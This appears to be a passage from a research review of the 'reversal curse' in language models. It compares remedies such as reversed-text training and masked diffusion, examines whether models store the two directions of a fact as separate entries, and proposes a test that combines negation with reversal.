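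Training on reversed text worked reliably only when names stayed intact. In a small artificial task, half of the facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test covered the other half in reverse. Ordinary training scored zero. Reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five. Keeping the words within each name in their normal order gave 100% for both lengths. Reversing the order of randomly cut segments also worked if the segments were long enough to contain a whole name.

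Models trained on reversed text could still fail to recall a name from a single detail. Golovneva and colleagues reversed 100,000 invented biographies that each began with the person's name. A model trained on them named the person with 99.0% accuracy when a question gave six details, but with zero accuracy when it gave only the birth date. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the details, so the model had learned to predict it from the details together and not from any one of them.

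The gains were small for facts learned in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and the other on half as much text in both directions. When asked to name the celebrity child of a given parent, the ordinary model succeeded within ten attempts 3.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the other. Training in both directions slightly reduced general ability, lowering the average score on a set of standard tests from 49.4% to 47.6%.

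Masked diffusion models avoid part of the problem without special training data. They generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order and, like BERT, are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens. If the text is "Alice's child is Bob", training sometimes hides "Alice", and the model has to predict it from "Bob".

Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "[blank]'s child is Bob" puts the clue after the blank, whereas the reversed question, "Bob's parent is [blank]", puts it before. In their one-layer model, the support that "Bob" gives to "Alice" is a product:

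attention from the blank to "Bob" × strength of the stored link from "Bob" to "Alice"

Moving the blank changes only the attention. The stored link is the same, so the model can use it in the new position as long as it still attends to "Bob". The researchers tested this by changing how the model represents word order. With sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5% when position information was mixed in with the words. It was 43.1% with a method that most current models use, which affects only attention, and 99.8% with one that changes attention even less. An autoregressive model of the same depth scored zero.

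The 99.8% is not evidence that the model learned anything about inverses. The sequences contained pairs of letters and no relation words, so a model that ignored order would also score 100%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when it will reverse facts that it shouldn't. The theory does suggest how BERT could reverse too much while autoregressive models reverse too little. A masked model such as BERT is trained to predict each name from the other whether or not the relation is symmetric.

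Large diffusion models still have a milder version of the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B". It answered 92.0% of the questions worded "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% of those worded "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of those worded "Whose parent is B?". Much of the loss may come from unfamiliar wording rather than direction, because the model also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which goes from child to parent like the training text. Hiding whole names at once, adding reversed versions of 200 of the facts to the training data, and making other changes raised the score on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7% to 49.8%.

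The next table gives the main result for each remedy. The experiments used different facts and models, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Remedy | Model | Facts | Reversed questions right without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward text, names kept intact | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Invented people | 0% | 89.7% |
| Backward text, random segments | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Invented people | 0% | 99.0% |
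| Identity bridge, reworded | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Invented couples | About 0% | About 50% |
| Masked diffusion | Two models, 7 and 8 billion parameters | Parents and children | 0.5–15.9% (autoregressive models) | 43.7–54.0% |

Jeon and colleagues chose Qwen 3.5 4B, one of the autoregressive models in the last row, because it is a newer model designed for reasoning. It correctly answered at least 99% of the parent–child questions in the trained direction and 3% or less in reverse.

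### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers the reversed question may have worked out the answer from the original fact or learned the reversed fact separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models that reversed nearly all the held-out facts about 20 invented relations, and tried to find out which of the two had happened. Besides masked models, they trained autoregressive models that read a copy of the sentence with some of it hidden and then predicted the complete sentence.

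They then repeated the training but never hid the entity that comes first in the original sentence. Reversed accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model on all three sets of facts they tried this on:

| Facts | Masked model | Autoregressive model with masking | Either model, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
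| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the models could answer "Who directed this film?" only if training had sometimes required them to predict the director from the film. That was not enough for the masked model, which reliably succeeded on the invented relations only when training hid both entities at different times. The plain identity bridge also required predicting the first entity, since the answer in "The name of Alice is Alice" is "Alice", but it didn't help Llama 3.2.

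Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just before they answered a question and its reversal. The two were no more alike than the activity for unrelated facts, although they should have been if the model had a single record of the fact, even with different answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between a fact and its reversal. It could not tell this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts in the autoregressive model, and in the masked model it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, but note that the classifier could have missed a more complicated relationship.

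This fits Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which the links from "Alice" to "Bob" and from "Bob" to "Alice" are separate, and masked training strengthens both. If that is right, most of these remedies give a model practice at predicting A from B rather than teaching it to infer "B is A" from "A is B", so a correct answer to a reversed question is closer to recall than to inference.

Golovneva and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models like BERT did not overcome the reversal curse. That result seems to conflict with the 86.4% for invented celebrities, but the tasks were different, and Coda-Forno and colleagues had shown their models many other facts in both directions.

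### A test that needs negation and reversal

The reversal curse does not explain the failures on negation described earlier. In Kassner and Schütze's balanced corpus, "Ada is good" and "Ada is not bad" both start with Ada, so the model doesn't have to reverse anything. But to get from "if A then B" to its contrapositive, "if not B then not A", a model has to handle "not" and also go from B back to A.

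Berglund and colleagues suggested that later experiments study logical implications, but their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which does not follow. If every guide is tall, a villager who is not a guide may still be tall. "Not Y implies not X" does follow. An experiment based on the printed example would score a fallacy as correct.

Suppose the training text contains the rule "Every guide is tall", and each question supplies one new fact about a villager in the prompt. The model then has to recall only the rule. Four learners would answer as follows:

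| Question | Right answer | One-way learner | Two-way learner that ignores "not" | Learner that reads "every guide is tall" as "guides and tall people are the same" | Logical learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil is a guide. Is Gil tall? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dan is not tall. Is Dan a guide? | no | can't tell | yes | no | no |
| Hal is tall. Is Hal a guide? | can't tell | can't tell | yes | yes | can't tell |
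| Ivy is not a guide. Is Ivy tall? | can't tell | can't tell | yes | no | can't tell |

The one-way learner gets only the contrapositive wrong out of the four questions. The learner that treats guides and tall people as the same group gets the contrapositive right but commits two fallacies. A test with only the question about Dan would give this second learner the same score as the logical learner.

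If an autoregressive model fails on Dan, the cause could be direction, negation or both. The question about Gil, the control in the village example, does not settle this, because it goes from guides to tallness in the same order as the rule. A better control is to train the model on a second wording of the rule as well. "Only tall villagers are guides" means the same as "Every guide is tall" but requires the model to predict "guides" after "tall". If the model then answered correctly about Dan, its earlier failure was probably due to direction. If it still failed, negation would be the more likely cause. The second wording might also lead the model to infer that all tall villagers are guides, so the question about Hal would still be necessary.

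The researchers should also test the models with the rule itself in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues' models could reverse facts in their prompts almost perfectly, so a failure on this test would suggest that the negation was the cause. InstructGPT scored below chance on questions in which negation reverses an entailment, even though both sentences were in its prompt. A model like that would fail the test after training regardless of the order in which the rule was stated.
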